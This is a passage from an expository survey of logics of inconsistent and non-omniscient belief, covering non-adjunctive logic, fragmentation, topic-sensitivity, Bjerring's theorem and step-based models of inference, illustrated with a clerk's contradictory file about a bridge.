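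The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a non-adjunctive logic in 1948. He based it on discussions, where a claim can count as asserted because one participant holds it, even if another denies it. In their 1979 book *The Logic of Inconsistency*, Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom used a similar principle to construct impossible worlds by superposing possible ones. A sentence is true at a superposed world if it is true at at least one of the component worlds.

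Suppose that O and L are true at a possible world u and false at a possible world v, and that M is false at both. At the superposition of u and v, O is true because of u, and not-O is true because of v. "O and not-O" is not true there, because it is true at neither component. O→L is true at both components, L is true because of u, and M is not true. The proof of explosion fails at the step from "O or M" and not-O to M, because those two premises are true at different components.

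This superposition gives the clerk L, but others do not. If we change u so that L is false there, O→L becomes false at u but remains true at v, where O is false. All three entries are then still true at the superposed world, although L is false at both components. The clerk can therefore rely on L only if O and O→L are true together at one component, which the three entries alone do not guarantee.

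Rescher and Ruth Manor had proposed a method in 1970 that keeps as many premises together as possible. A maximal consistent subset of a file is a set of entries that can all be true together, and that would lose this property if we added any other entry from the file. The bridge file has two such subsets:

- {O, O→L}, which entails L in classical logic.
- {not-O, O→L}, which entails neither L nor not-L.

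Neither subset entails M. If the clerk believes whatever follows from at least one subset, the clerk believes L and does not believe not-L. If a conclusion must follow from every subset, the clerk no longer believes L and keeps only the rule O→L and its consequences. This cautious result may be reasonable for someone who has no idea whether the bridge is open.

Requiring only one subset to entail a belief works well here partly because the file is so short. The file could naturally also say that lorries may not cross if the bridge is not open. One maximal subset would then entail L and the other would entail not-L, so the clerk would believe both. A ranking of the entries by reliability could decide between them, but it would have to come from outside the logic.

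Maximal consistent subsets preserve harmless inferences that superposed worlds can lose. Suppose the file also records that the ferry is running, and that the depot has staff whenever the ferry runs. Both maximal subsets contain these two entries, so the clerk can conclude that the depot has staff. In a superposition, the two entries may be true only at different components, and then the conclusion can fail even though the entries are unrelated to the contradiction.

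However, the method's results depend on how the clerk writes the file. If one line reads "the bridge is open and the ferry is running", the whole line conflicts with not-O, so the subset containing not-O must leave it out. That subset then loses the information that the ferry is running, which nobody has disputed.

### Fragmented belief

Lewis gave the idea of separate consistent parts a psychological interpretation. He had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet he did not believe everything. He explained this by saying that his belief system was divided into fragments, and that he used different fragments in different situations. The beliefs about the street's direction and the railway's direction belonged to different fragments, while the belief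 that they were parallel belonged to both. When the fragments came together, he revised his beliefs and concluded that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

On this view, a sentence is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to some fragment. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment is closed under classical logic, but the whole system is safely closed only under inferences from a single premise. Two premises may come from different fragments, so the inference from A and B to "A and B" can fail. This gives Lewis an objection to four-valued worlds, where the clause for "and" makes that inference valid. Lewis did not believe the conjunction of the three claims about the street and the railway, and four-valued worlds cannot represent this if all three claims are true at each accessible world.

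The clerk might have one fragment with O and O→L, used when sending out lorries, and another with not-O and O→L, used when printing notices of road closures. The clerk would then believe L when sending out lorries, would have no view about L when printing notices, and would never believe M. If the entries were divided differently, with O alone in one fragment, neither fragment would entail L. Fragments also cannot represent someone who accepts the single sentence "O and not-O", since under classical logic any fragment containing it would entail every sentence.

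A clerk who sees both entries together and telephones the bridge keeper is harder to explain with fragments, because the call seems to make sense only if one state of mind includes both entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about fiction. If a character in a novel produces a round square and mathematicians are amazed, dividing the novel into consistent parts doesn't explain their amazement. A defender of fragments could reply that the clerk is acting on a consistent belief that the file contains both O and not-O. This explains the call, but it makes the clerk's belief about the sentences in the file rather than about the bridge.

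### Stalnaker's defence of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker combines fragments with beliefs about sentences to defend the view that every belief state is a set of possible worlds. Soysal explains how this works for mathematics in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. There is only one necessary proposition, the set of all possible worlds, and everyone believes it. Someone who does not know that 5,801 is prime lacks the information that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses this proposition. That fact is contingent, so possible worlds can represent ignorance of it.

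The difficulty returns if knowledge is closed under entailment. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of some theory expresses the necessary proposition, and that whatever is derivable from such axioms also expresses it. Take a theorem that Ola has never considered. The theorem is necessarily derivable from the axioms, so Ola automatically knows that it is. Ola's knowledge then entails that the theorem expresses the necessary proposition, so by closure Ola knows that too.

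Stalnaker answers that Ola's knowledge is in separate fragments, and that deduction consists in bringing them together. Some failures of reasoning do look like this. Soysal borrows an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo of a person stuck on a crossword clue whose answer is "dreamt". If asked, the person would immediately agree that "dreamt" is a six-letter English word ending in "mt". The person can use this information to answer the question but not to solve the crossword.

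Soysal argues that many other failures occur because the person lacks a way to compute the answer. Ola may write down all the axioms and rules, try to prove the theorem, and still not find a proof. Ola uses all the premises for one task, so there is no independent reason to assign them to different fragments. Chess players likewise do not forget the rules or the position when they fail to find a winning move. Soysal therefore proposes that knowing a mathematical sentence to be true requires both having the information and having an algorithm that reliably answers that the sentence is true within a limit on time, attention and other resources. Having such an algorithm for the axioms does not guarantee having one for the theorem, so knowledge on this view is not closed under entailment.

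This objection to fragments is persuasive, and it also applies to theories that divide beliefs by question, on which a person believes something only as an answer to a particular question. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, point out that the answers to any one question remain closed under entailment. If Chip believes that the security code on a bank card is 107, in answer to the question of what the code is, then Chip must also believe, in answer to the same question, that the code is prime. They add that a question is often hard for reasons other than the number of bits needed to represent its answer. Recording a chess position takes about 133 bits and recording whether it contains a forced checkmate takes one, but finding out whether it contains one can be far harder than finding out the position.

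### Restricting belief by subject matter

M is a strange conclusion for the clerk to draw partly because the file has nothing to do with museums. In 2020, Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Francesco Berto proposed a theory of knowledge that takes subject matter into account. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adopts their conception of topics in a theory of ignorance. Each atomic sentence has a topic, and any two topics a and b have a fusion, a⊕b. The topic of a compound sentence is the fusion of the topics of its atomic sentences, so "not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own. Topic a is part of topic b if a⊕b = b.

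The model also contains a topic K, which represents everything the agent grasps. In the corresponding account of belief, the agent believes A if A is true at every accessible world and the topic of A is part of K. Kubyshkina and Petrolo illustrate the second condition with an example from Stalnaker. William III of England had views about whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war, and either it can avoid nuclear war or it cannot". William could believe the shorter sentence without believing the longer one, because the longer one's topic includes nuclear war, which he did not grasp.

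The topic condition can block the first inference in the proof of explosion, since "O or M" has a topic that O lacks. By itself, though, it is a poor defence against contradictions. If all accessible worlds must be possible, the clerk has no accessible worlds, as in the standard model, and so believes every sentence whose topic is part of K, including L, not-L and "O and not-O". The clerk presumably knows what a museum is, so K includes museums and the clerk believes M too. Restricting K to the topics in the file would exclude M, but only until someone added an entry about the museum's opening hours. Silva reports that Hawke, Özgün and Berto's account also uses fragmentation.

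Topics also fail to distinguish some sentences that are necessarily true. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it is true at every possible world, and so is the sentence "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not". The two sentences have the same topic, so anyone who knows that sentence would also know that the conjecture is true. Silva solves this by combining topics with four-valued worlds, where the conjecture can be false even if it is necessarily true.

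In Silva's model, each question selects a set of worlds. "Is the bridge open?" selects the worlds where O is only true or only false, though other sentences may still be both or neither there. An agent knows A relative to a question if A is true at every accessible world the question selects, and knows A without qualification if the agent knows it relative to some question. This restores an inference that fails with plain four-valued worlds. Given O and O→L without not-O, a question about both O and L excludes the worlds where O is both true and false. L is true at all the remaining accessible worlds, so the agent knows L. Silva also wants an agent to be able to know O without knowing "O or M". This requires an extra condition, topic inclusion, because a four-valued world that makes O true also makes "O or M" true.

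This model is not meant to cover the clerk's full file, because nobody can know both O and not-O. If we apply the same definitions to belief, the question "Is the bridge open?" selects none of the clerk's accessible worlds, since O is both true and false at all of them, so the clerk believes everything relative to that question. We can prevent this by adding that a question gives rise to no beliefs if it selects no accessible world. The clerk then believes neither L nor M, because other questions still select accessible worlds where these sentences are not true.

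### Confining contradictions to a belief context

*Qiana* (Coumes, Paris and colleagues, 2025) drops addition from reasoning about beliefs without using worlds or topics. It extends first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", with names for sentences, so that a formula can be about another formula. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, it uses ist(c, A) to state that A is true in context c. A context can be a story, a newspaper article or a person's beliefs.

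A few axioms determine what follows within a context. They permit inferring A from "A and B", adding or removing a double negation, rearranging and distributing "and" and "or", applying a general claim to an instance, and using disjunctive syllogism. Coumes and colleagues illustrate them with a Romeo who believes that Juliet is dead, that she has a pulse, that anyone with a pulse is alive, and that nobody is both alive and dead. It follows that he believes Juliet is dead and believes she is not dead, but not that he believes unrelated claims such as that Elvis is alive.

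In the context of the clerk's beliefs, disjunctive syllogism yields L from O and "not-O or L". Neither not-L nor M follows. To derive M, the clerk would first need "O or M", and no axiom allows a new disjunct to be added. Coumes and colleagues show that including addition as an axiom would bring explosion back inside the context.

Qiana is fully classical outside contexts, so its protection against explosion depends on what else a theory assumes. The Qiana version of *Romeo and Juliet* assumes that whatever Friar Laurence says is true. The same assumption about the clerk's file would make O and not-O both hold outside any context, and every sentence would follow. Qiana can therefore represent a person who trusts a contradictory file, as long as the theory describing that person does not also assume that the file is true.

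The table gives the results for the original three entries, with O→L read as "not-O or L" unless stated otherwise.

| Approach | Does the clerk believe L? | Does the clerk believe M? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-valued worlds | no | no |
| Four-valued worlds, with a separate clause for the arrow | yes | no |
| Unit propagation with addition | yes | yes |
| Superposed worlds | only if O and O→L share a component | no |
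| Maximal consistent subsets, where one is enough | yes | no |
| Maximal consistent subsets, where all must agree | no | no |
| Fragments | only in a fragment with O and O→L | no |
| Topics with possible worlds | yes, and also not-L | yes, if K includes museums |
| Topics with four-valued worlds, adapted to belief | no | no |
| Qiana | yes | no |

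## Obvious and hidden contradictions

The clerk's file contradicts itself in its first two entries. People also hold conflicting beliefs without noticing the conflict, and these were the cases that interested David Lewis. In a letter to Graham Priest, published in 2004, Lewis found paraconsistent logic a little off the topic because it dealt with blatantly impossible situations. He himself reasoned about "subtly impossible situations" and rejected any supposition that led to a blatant impossibility. He could see many uses for impossible worlds if someone could separate the subtle ones from the blatant ones, but he did not understand how to do it.

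Four-valued worlds do not help here. Jago (2013) points out in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* that if the sentences true at such a world cannot all be true together, then some sentence is both true and false there. (If no atomic sentence had the value "both", we could change every "neither" to "true only" and get a possible world where those sentences are all still true.) But someone who wonders whether an unproved theorem is false is not imagining a number with contradictory properties.

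### Counting steps

Suppose the clerk has a second file, with a new atomic sentence W, "the wind is light":

- The bridge is open (O).
- The wind is light (W).
- If the bridge is open, then lorries may cross if the wind is light (O→(W→L)).
- Lorries may not cross (not-L).

No entry is the negation of another. The clerk has to use modus ponens twice to find the contradiction, first to derive W→L and then to derive L.

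Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), uses this pattern to make Lewis's distinction precise:

A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if you can derive a sentence and its negation from it by applying an inference rule at most once. Any other inconsistent set is subtly inconsistent.

By this definition, the second file contains a hidden contradiction. If we replaced its first three entries with W and W→L, the contradiction would be obvious.

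The limit of one step is a convenience, and Bjerring would accept any small fixed number. What matters is that the definition counts inferences and ignores the length of sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is short, yet neither it nor its negation is obviously false. A long sentence that joins not-A to many repetitions of A seems obviously false despite its length. (Depending on how we bracket the repetitions, this sentence can take two steps to refute, which is a good reason not to take the number one too seriously.)

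The aim is to model an agent who can miss a hidden contradiction but never an obvious one. Bjerring assumes that such an agent knows whatever follows from its knowledge in one step, and says that the results carry over to belief. Some such competence seems necessary to explain ordinary behaviour. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), describe someone who sees heavy snow, believes that heavy snow calls for a winter jacket, and puts one on. We can't explain why the person puts on the jacket without assuming that they concluded the weather called for it.

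This ideal fits a clerk who trusts the second file and has not yet noticed anything wrong, but not a clerk who knowingly works from the first file, since O and not-O contradict each other before anyone infers anything.

### Bjerring's theorem

Let worlds be sets of sentences, so that a sentence is true at a world if the world contains it. A maximal world contains each sentence or its negation, and perhaps both. Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

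1. Some of the worlds are impossible.
2. None of the worlds is partial.
3. None of the worlds contains an obvious contradiction.

The second file shows why. A maximal world that contains its four entries must also contain either W→L or not-(W→L).

- If it contains W→L, modus ponens with W gives L, but the world contains not-L.
- If it contains not-(W→L), modus ponens with O and O→(W→L) gives W→L, which is the sentence it negates.

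In both cases, one step is enough to derive a contradiction. The contradiction in the file takes two steps only because the file omits the intermediate line, and a maximal world must contain either that line or its negation.

The general proof uses a language with only "not" and the arrow, from which we can define "and" and "or". It assumes that an agent can use modus ponens, and can infer both A and not-B from not-(A→B) in one step. The first part of the proof shows that a set of sentences S describes a possible world if it meets two requirements for all sentences A and B:

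- (i) S contains not-A exactly when it does not contain A.
- (ii) S contains A→B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

To see this, let each atomic sentence be true if S contains it and false otherwise. It follows by induction on sentence length that any sentence is true exactly when S contains it. If this holds for A, then not-A is true exactly when S lacks A, which by (i) is exactly when S contains not-A. If it holds for A and B, then A→B is true exactly when S lacks A or contains B, which by (ii) is exactly when S contains A→B. So this assignment makes every sentence in S true.

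Now take any maximal world that is impossible. It must violate (i) or (ii), and there are four ways to do so:

| What goes wrong | What the maximal world contains | Steps to a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| (i) fails | A, not-A | none |
| It contains A→B and A but lacks B | A, A→B, not-B | one, by modus ponens |
| It lacks A→B and also lacks A | not-A, not-(A→B) | one, by inferring A |
| It lacks A→B but contains B | B, not-(A→B) | one, by inferring not-B |

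The negations in the middle column follow from maximality, because a maximal world contains the negation of any sentence it lacks. Every impossible maximal world therefore contains an obvious contradiction, which proves the theorem.

Bjerring, in *Problems in Epistemic Space* (2014), shows that the result holds for any complete set of rules, provided that each line of a proof is an axiom or follows directly from earlier lines. Suppose that a maximal world is inconsistent but does not contain any sentence together with its negation. Some proof from its sentences then reaches a sentence that it lacks. Consider the first line that the world lacks. The world contains all the earlier lines, so this line follows from its sentences in one step. Since the world is maximal, it also contains the negation of this line, so that one step exposes a contradiction.

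This second proof targets Jago's earlier proposal (2009) to rank inconsistent worlds by how many steps it takes to refute them. If the worlds are maximal, there is nothing to rank, because refuting any of them takes at most one step.

Bjerring concludes that models with maximal worlds can describe only agents who are logically omniscient and agents who may fail at even the simplest reasoning. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the theorem supports. In Priest's logic of paradox, every sentence is true, false or both, so its worlds are maximal. The impossible ones contain obvious contradictions, but any world that contains "A and B" still contains A. An agent with access to these worlds is not omniscient but can still infer A from "A and B". But the agent cannot rule out every obvious contradiction, which was the one thing Lewis wanted to be able to do.

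### Closure one step at a time

Partial worlds escape the theorem. A world that contains the four entries of the second file and nothing else is impossible, but no single step refutes it. There is, however, a second argument, which does not assume that worlds are maximal. Bjerring and Skipper show that no agent can satisfy all of the following:

1. The agent believes every premise in some set.
2. The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs in one step.
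3. The agent does not believe q, which a chain of single steps derives from the premises.

Call the lines of the chain q₁, q₂ and so on, ending with q. The agent believes the premises, so by the second condition it believes q₁, and then by the same condition it believes q₂. Repeating this step shows that the agent believes q, which contradicts the third condition. The same argument applies to worlds: a world that contains every one-step consequence of its sentences also contains everything that any chain of steps derives from them.

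If a clerk with the second file believes every easy consequence of its entries, the clerk believes W→L, then L, and so both L and not-L. Addition gives "L or M", and disjunctive syllogism with not-L gives M, that the museum is shut. Requiring the clerk to draw every easy inference therefore brings explosion back.

We could avoid M by leaving addition or disjunctive syllogism off the list of easy steps, but the agent would still believe everything the remaining rules yield, as with four-valued worlds. Bjerring and Skipper object that this misdescribes many limited reasoners. A program that generates proofs in classical logic uses only classical rules, and misses theorems because it runs out of time.

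Rational agents seem to know the trivial consequences of what they know, but they do not know all the consequences, and these two claims are incompatible. Jago emphasises that this problem does not come from possible-worlds semantics, since we can state it without mentioning worlds. Jago calls a failure to know a trivial consequence an epistemic oversight. Anyone who is not omniscient must have some oversights, but attributing a particular one to somebody seems to imply that the person is irrational.

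Dividing beliefs into fragments does not solve this, because a person can use all the axioms of a theory at once and still miss a theorem. Jago adds that the person may also come to believe the conjunction of the axioms. The conjunction belongs to a single fragment, which is closed under logic, so the person now believes every theorem. On this account, proving a theorem takes no work beyond joining the axioms with "and".

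Any account of a non-omniscient agent must therefore give up the second condition. Existing accounts differ in what they replace it with and in which condition of Bjerring's theorem they reject.

| Account | Condition rejected in the theorem | Treatment of one-step consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds only | some worlds are impossible | the agent believes all of them, and so is omniscient |
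| Maximal impossible worlds | no obvious contradictions | the agent can miss some |
| Partial worlds without obvious contradictions | no partial worlds | the agent can miss some |
| Jago's account | no partial worlds | the agent misses some, but never determinately |
| Bjerring and Skipper's account | no partial worlds, and no obvious contradictions | the agent can miss some, but is able to infer them |

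### Partial worlds

Partial worlds seem at first to be what Lewis needed, because the world that contains only the second file's four entries looks possible until someone reasons for two steps. Bjerring allows that a model with such worlds might succeed, but doubts the motivation for them. If we want partial worlds because people are unaware of some topics, we could instead remove those topics from the language and keep the worlds maximal.

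The more serious doubt is about how partial a world may be. Suppose a world contains "O and W" but no other sentence, not even O or "if O then O". Bjerring asks whether a competent agent can rule out such a world, and either answer creates a problem.

If the agent cannot rule out a world that lacks "if O then O", that world may be accessible, and the agent may then fail to believe one of the simplest logical truths. To prevent this, we could assume that the agent can rule out any world that lacks a one-step consequence of the sentences it contains. But if a world lacks a more distant consequence of its sentences, then some line in the proof of that consequence is the first one the world lacks. That line follows in one step from sentences in the world, so the agent can rule the world out. Only worlds closed under logic remain, and the agent is logically omniscient again.

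As an intermediate answer, we could let the agent rule out only worlds that contain a conjunction without its parts. Beliefs would then be closed under one rule, which is harmless because it yields only parts of sentences the agent already believes. But that rule is not enough for a competent clerk, who must also infer L from O and O→L. If we add modus ponens, the clerk must believe the last line of every chain of conditionals, even one with a million links.

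Bjerring goes further and recommends giving up the principle that an agent gains information exactly when it eliminates worlds. On this view, someone who works out an easy consequence learns something without ruling out any scenario. Felappi, in *Content, the Possible and the Impossible*, raises a similar doubt about simpler cases. I can learn that your name is Suzy when I can't think of any other name, so it is odd to say that I ruled the others out. One could reply that I am merely disposed to rule them out, but Felappi answers that this makes knowledge a matter of behaviour and leaves it unclear why we need sets of worlds as its content.

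### Indeterminate oversights

Jago keeps the idea that knowledge rules out worlds and accepts that every ordinary agent misses some trivial consequence, but proposes that there is never a determinate fact about which one. Jago compares this to vague words such as "greedy". A party guest who takes three sweets is not greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the smallest number that counts as greedy. Similarly, a long proof may lead from premises a person clearly knows to a conclusion they clearly do not know, although nobody can say at which line the knowledge stops.

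In Jago's model, a world consists of two sets of sentences, those true there and those false there, and a sentence may be in neither set. A world's rank is the number of lines in the shortest proof that those truths and falsehoods cannot go together. Possible worlds have infinite rank. Only worlds ranked above a vague cut-off count as scenarios that an agent could take seriously.

For the second file, a world where O and O→(W→L) are true and W→L is false has rank three. A world where the file's first three entries are true, L is false and no other sentence is true or false has rank five. If the cut-off lies between these ranks, the clerk can take the second world seriously but not the first. W→L must then be neither true nor false at the second world, because either value would lower its rank to three. If W→L were false, the world would have the same contradiction as the first, and if it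 were true, a single modus ponens would yield L, which is false there. Jago's model therefore depends on partial worlds as well.

Suppose the clerk determinately believes O and O→(W→L). Under one accessibility relation, W→L is not false at any accessible world, but some accessible worlds leave it unsettled, so the clerk does not believe it. Jago allows another, equally acceptable relation that drops the impossible worlds where W→L is unsettled, and under that relation the clerk does believe it. A claim is determinate only if it holds under every acceptable relation, so it is not determinate that the clerk fails to believe W→L. Jago proves the general result for knowledge, that it is never determinate that an agent fails to know a trivial consequence of what it determinately knows. Since we should not assert what is indeterminate, we are never entitled to say that someone has missed a particular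 trivial consequence.

This solution does not need impossible worlds. Caret's *Simple Semantics for Logics of Indeterminate Epistemic Closure* obtains the same principle from a model that has only possible worlds but also gives each sentence a finer-grained content. The paper supplies axioms for the resulting logics. Caret concedes that which inferences count as trivial depends entirely on the rules we start with. In Caret's system, modus ponens takes three lines, while inferring A→C from A→B and B→C takes seven. If the second inference were a basic rule, it would be one of the easiest. We therefore can't use the ranking to determine which steps real people find easy. Felappi adds that the ranking covers only steps that depend on logical words, although anyone who learns that grass is green should also conclude that grass is coloured. Felappi thinks extra rules for the meanings of words like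 "green" could fix this.

Other critics deny that we need the indeterminacy. Silva argues that a rational person can miss a trivial consequence because they are tired, they lack time, or the consequence is irrelevant. Bjerring and Skipper object that the comparison with "greedy" assumes what it is meant to support, since it works only if we already agree that nobody can locate the missed step.

They also offer a counterexample, a simple artificial agent that believes p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on up to p₍ₖ₋₁₎→pₖ, and nothing else. The agent can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not believe, so we know exactly what it has overlooked.

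Jago could reply that the agent believes p₂ implicitly, because it would say yes if asked, which is the test Jago recommends for implicit belief. But this only moves the oversight from p₂ to p₃. If the agent implicitly believes p₂, then p₃ is one step away from its beliefs p₂ and p₂→p₃. Yet the agent could not answer if asked about p₃, because deriving it from its stored beliefs takes two applications of modus ponens. So it determinately misses p₃. Indeterminacy is a plausible feature of people, who have no sharp limit on how far they can reason, but it seems to come from the lack of a sharp limit and not from rationality itself.

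Bjerring and Skipper raise a further difficulty. Suppose we ask a competent agent about each trivial consequence of its beliefs in turn, and it says yes every time. Each answer is good evidence that the agent believes that consequence. Yet if the agent is not omniscient, it must have lacked at least one of these beliefs, and saying that it is indeterminate which one does not explain how the agent answered every question correctly. Their explanation is that the agent did not believe all the answers beforehand but could infer each one when asked.

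## Belief that grows by steps of inference

If an agent can answer a question correctly without already believing the answer, a list of its current beliefs leaves out part of its competence. Bjerring and Skipper therefore extend the impossible-worlds model to cover what an agent can infer as well as what it believes. They keep Hintikka's clause for belief and use open worlds, but count an agent as competent if it could come to believe each simple consequence of its beliefs in a few steps of inference.

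How far the agent can reason depends on R, a set of inference rules such as modus ponens, and on n, the number of times the agent can easily apply them. A consequence is trivial if it follows within n applications. Bjerring and Skipper count an agent as competent if it can immediately answer "yes" when asked about any trivial consequence of its beliefs. Both R and n vary between agents. An experienced logician may see at once that "if not-B then not-A" entails "not both A and not-B", while a first-year student has to work it out.

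### Expanding a world

Any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences is the set of truths at some open world, so reasoning can lead from one such world to another where more sentences are true:

> The n-radius of an impossible world v is the set of impossible worlds where (a) everything true at v is still true, and (b) every true sentence follows from the truths at v in at most n steps, using the rules in R.

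The n-radius of a possible world contains only that world, because all the consequences of its truths are already true there.

An agent usually has several accessible worlds, and reasoning has to affect all of them. A choice selects one world from the n-radius of each accessible world. The selected worlds become the accessible worlds after the agent has reasoned.

⟨n⟩BA, "the agent believes A after some n steps of reasoning", is true at w if and only if A is true at every world in at least one choice.

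Suppose the clerk has deleted not-O and kept O and O→L, and that modus ponens is the only rule in R. The clerk has access to two open worlds. Only O and O→L are true at j, while at k the museum is shut as well, so M is also true. The 1-radius of j contains j and j+L, the world that results from adding L. The 1-radius of k contains k and k+L. This gives four choices:

| World chosen for j | World chosen for k | Would the clerk believe L? |
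|---|---|---|
| j | k | no |
| j+L | k | no |
| j | k+L | no |
| j+L | k+L | yes |

The top row is the clerk's present state, in which the clerk does not believe L. The bottom row shows that the clerk could come to believe L, so ⟨1⟩BL is true. ⟨1⟩BM is false because M is not true at any world in the radius of j.

A companion operator, [n], describes what holds after n steps of inference, whichever steps the agent chooses. The formula [n]BA is true exactly when the agent already believes A, because the agent can always choose to draw no new conclusion.

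### The main theorem

Bjerring and Skipper prove that these abilities add up:

> If C follows from A₁, …, Aₖ within n steps in R, and the agent can come to believe each Aᵢ in mᵢ steps, then it can come to believe C in n + m₁ + … + mₖ steps.

For example, an agent that can reach A in one step and A→C in two can reach C in four, because applying modus ponens takes one more step.

The most useful corollary is that if C follows within n steps from premises the agent already believes, then ⟨n⟩BC is true. The premises are true at every accessible world. If the world is impossible, we can add C to its truths and get a world in its n-radius, assuming that extra sentences never block a derivation. If the world is possible, C is already true there, provided that the rules in R are classically valid. We can therefore choose the expanded world in the first case and the original world in the second, so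 that C is true at every chosen world.

Axiom K requires an agent who believes A and A→C to believe C, but the corollary requires only that the agent can come to believe C. This avoids logical omniscience, because an agent may be able to infer a consequence without yet believing it, and it can't use that consequence as a premise until it has inferred it.

The clerk can reach L in two steps from the file about the wind, which contains a hidden contradiction (O, W, O→(W→L) and not-L). Since expansion never removes a sentence, the clerk then believes both L and not-L. So the model can represent how a hidden contradiction becomes explicit, but not the clerk giving up one of the entries in response.

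### Explosion through the rules

In the full bridge file, the clerk has access to one open world, i, where only O, not-O and O→L are true. Whether the clerk can reach M from i depends entirely on R:

| Rules in R | Steps to L | Steps to M |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 1 | never |
| Modus ponens and addition | 1 | never |
| Modus ponens, addition and disjunctive syllogism | 1 | 2 |
| Modus ponens and a rule that infers anything from A and not-A | 1 | 1 |

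In the third row, the clerk reaches M by the usual proof of explosion. The clerk's present beliefs are the same in every row. Impossible worlds therefore let the clerk hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, but they do not stop the clerk from inferring everything from those beliefs.

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open whether R contains an "explosion rule". They say that classically inclined philosophers may include one and that others may take their rules from a paraconsistent logic, which makes the proposal "general enough to accommodate various views". But leaving out the rule does not prevent explosion if R still contains both addition and disjunctive syllogism.

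With those two rules and n = 2, the clerk can derive every sentence from O and not-O within two steps. By the test for competence, the clerk should therefore be able to say immediately that the museum is shut, and also that it is not shut. The radius limits the length of each derivation but not the number of sentences the agent may add, so the 2-radius of i contains a world where every sentence is true. A single expansion can then make the clerk's belief state trivial.

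An earlier version of the model, from 2015, prevented explosion by excluding agents like the clerk. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) describes this version, in which no impossible world contained both a sentence and its negation. Solaki objected that an agent who believes A, A→C and not-C could then never reach C, because no expansion could contain both C and not-C. The agent would fail the test for competence merely because its beliefs were inconsistent. The published model drops the restriction, so it allows for the clerk but has to rely on R to prevent explosion.

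### Weaker rules or fewer steps

We could remove addition or disjunctive syllogism from R. This has an advantage over four-valued worlds, because the clerk need not believe every consequence in the weaker logic. But without disjunctive syllogism, the clerk can't draw some useful conclusions from consistent files, which is also a problem with four-valued worlds.

Removing addition would block some useful inferences, although it seems less harmful because people rarely infer "O or M" from O for its own sake. Suppose the file contains the rule "if the bridge is open or the ferry is running, the depot has staff". A clerk who knows only that the ferry is running needs addition to apply it. We could instead let the clerk infer A→C from "(A or B)→C", but this can bring addition back. A clerk who can also prove "if O or M, then O or M" could infer O→(O or M), and then infer "O or M" from O by modus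 ponens.

Another option is to keep the classical rules and limit inference to n steps. With n = 1, the clerk can reach L from the bridge file and can't reach M, but also can't find the contradiction in the file about the wind, which takes two steps. With n = 2, the clerk finds that contradiction but can also reach M from the bridge file, so no single value of n gives the right result for both files.

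The limit also applies only to one stretch of reasoning. After one step the clerk may believe "O or M", and one more step from the new belief state gives M. To prevent the clerk from ever inferring M, the model would need a rule for when the clerk stops reasoning.

In the 2017 thesis, Solaki asks why n steps are manageable but n + 1 are too many, and suggests that the vagueness Jago emphasised returns here. Solaki adds that the theorem establishes what an agent can infer, while the test for competence concerns what we should expect the agent to infer. There may be a short derivation that the agent never looks for.

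### What a step costs

*The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) replaces the general limit with a supply of resources that shrinks as the agent reasons, and specifies how much each rule uses. The supply can include several resources, such as time and memory. An agent can apply a rule only if the rule is available to it and it has enough resources left. Solaki points to experiments in which people find modus tollens (from A→B and not-B, infer not-A) harder than modus ponens. A plain count of steps would not capture this difference.

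Solaki's example is a puzzle about two children, each with mud on their forehead. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Both say no. One child can now reason as follows:

1. If I am clean, the other child will not say no.
2. So if the other child says no, I am muddy. (from 1, by transposition)
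3. The other child said no.
4. So I am muddy. (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

Solaki gives the child 5 units of time and 7 of memory. Transposition takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory, and modus ponens takes 2 of each. After line 2 the child has no time left, so it never reaches line 4. The numbers are illustrative, and Solaki leaves measuring the real values to psychologists.

The effort that inference takes explains why reasoning stops, but it does little to prevent explosion. Addition and disjunctive syllogism take the same effort whether or not the file is consistent, so a reasoner with enough resources for ordinary work will usually have enough to derive M.

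Solaki deals with contradictions separately. No world in this model may contain both a sentence and its negation, and if applying a rule would produce such a pair, the agent eliminates the world. For example, in the world where only the four entries of the file about the wind are true, one use of modus ponens adds W→L. A second would add L, which contradicts not-L, so the agent eliminates that world. This comes close to what Lewis wanted, since a world that looks possible at first turns out not to be. But the model excludes the world i from the start.

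Solaki's model is about knowledge, so it never eliminates the actual world. If we adapted it to belief, it might eliminate the only accessible world. The clerk would then have no accessible worlds and would believe everything, as in the standard model. Solaki's models also rank worlds by plausibility, so the clerk could fall back on the most plausible worlds that remain. The ranking would determine which entry the clerk gives up.

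Other logics also account for the effort that inference takes. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) measure it in a logic with three truth values. Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019), in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, combine slow, step-by-step inference with a fast process that interprets new information in light of what the agent already believes.

### Dropping contradictory beliefs

Someone who finds both O and not-O in a file would normally stop relying on either until they had checked the bridge. Active logic is meant to model this response. It grew out of step logic, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) developed in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* for agents that reason in real time. They suggested that for such agents, correcting errors is much the same as non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can make an agent withdraw a conclusion.

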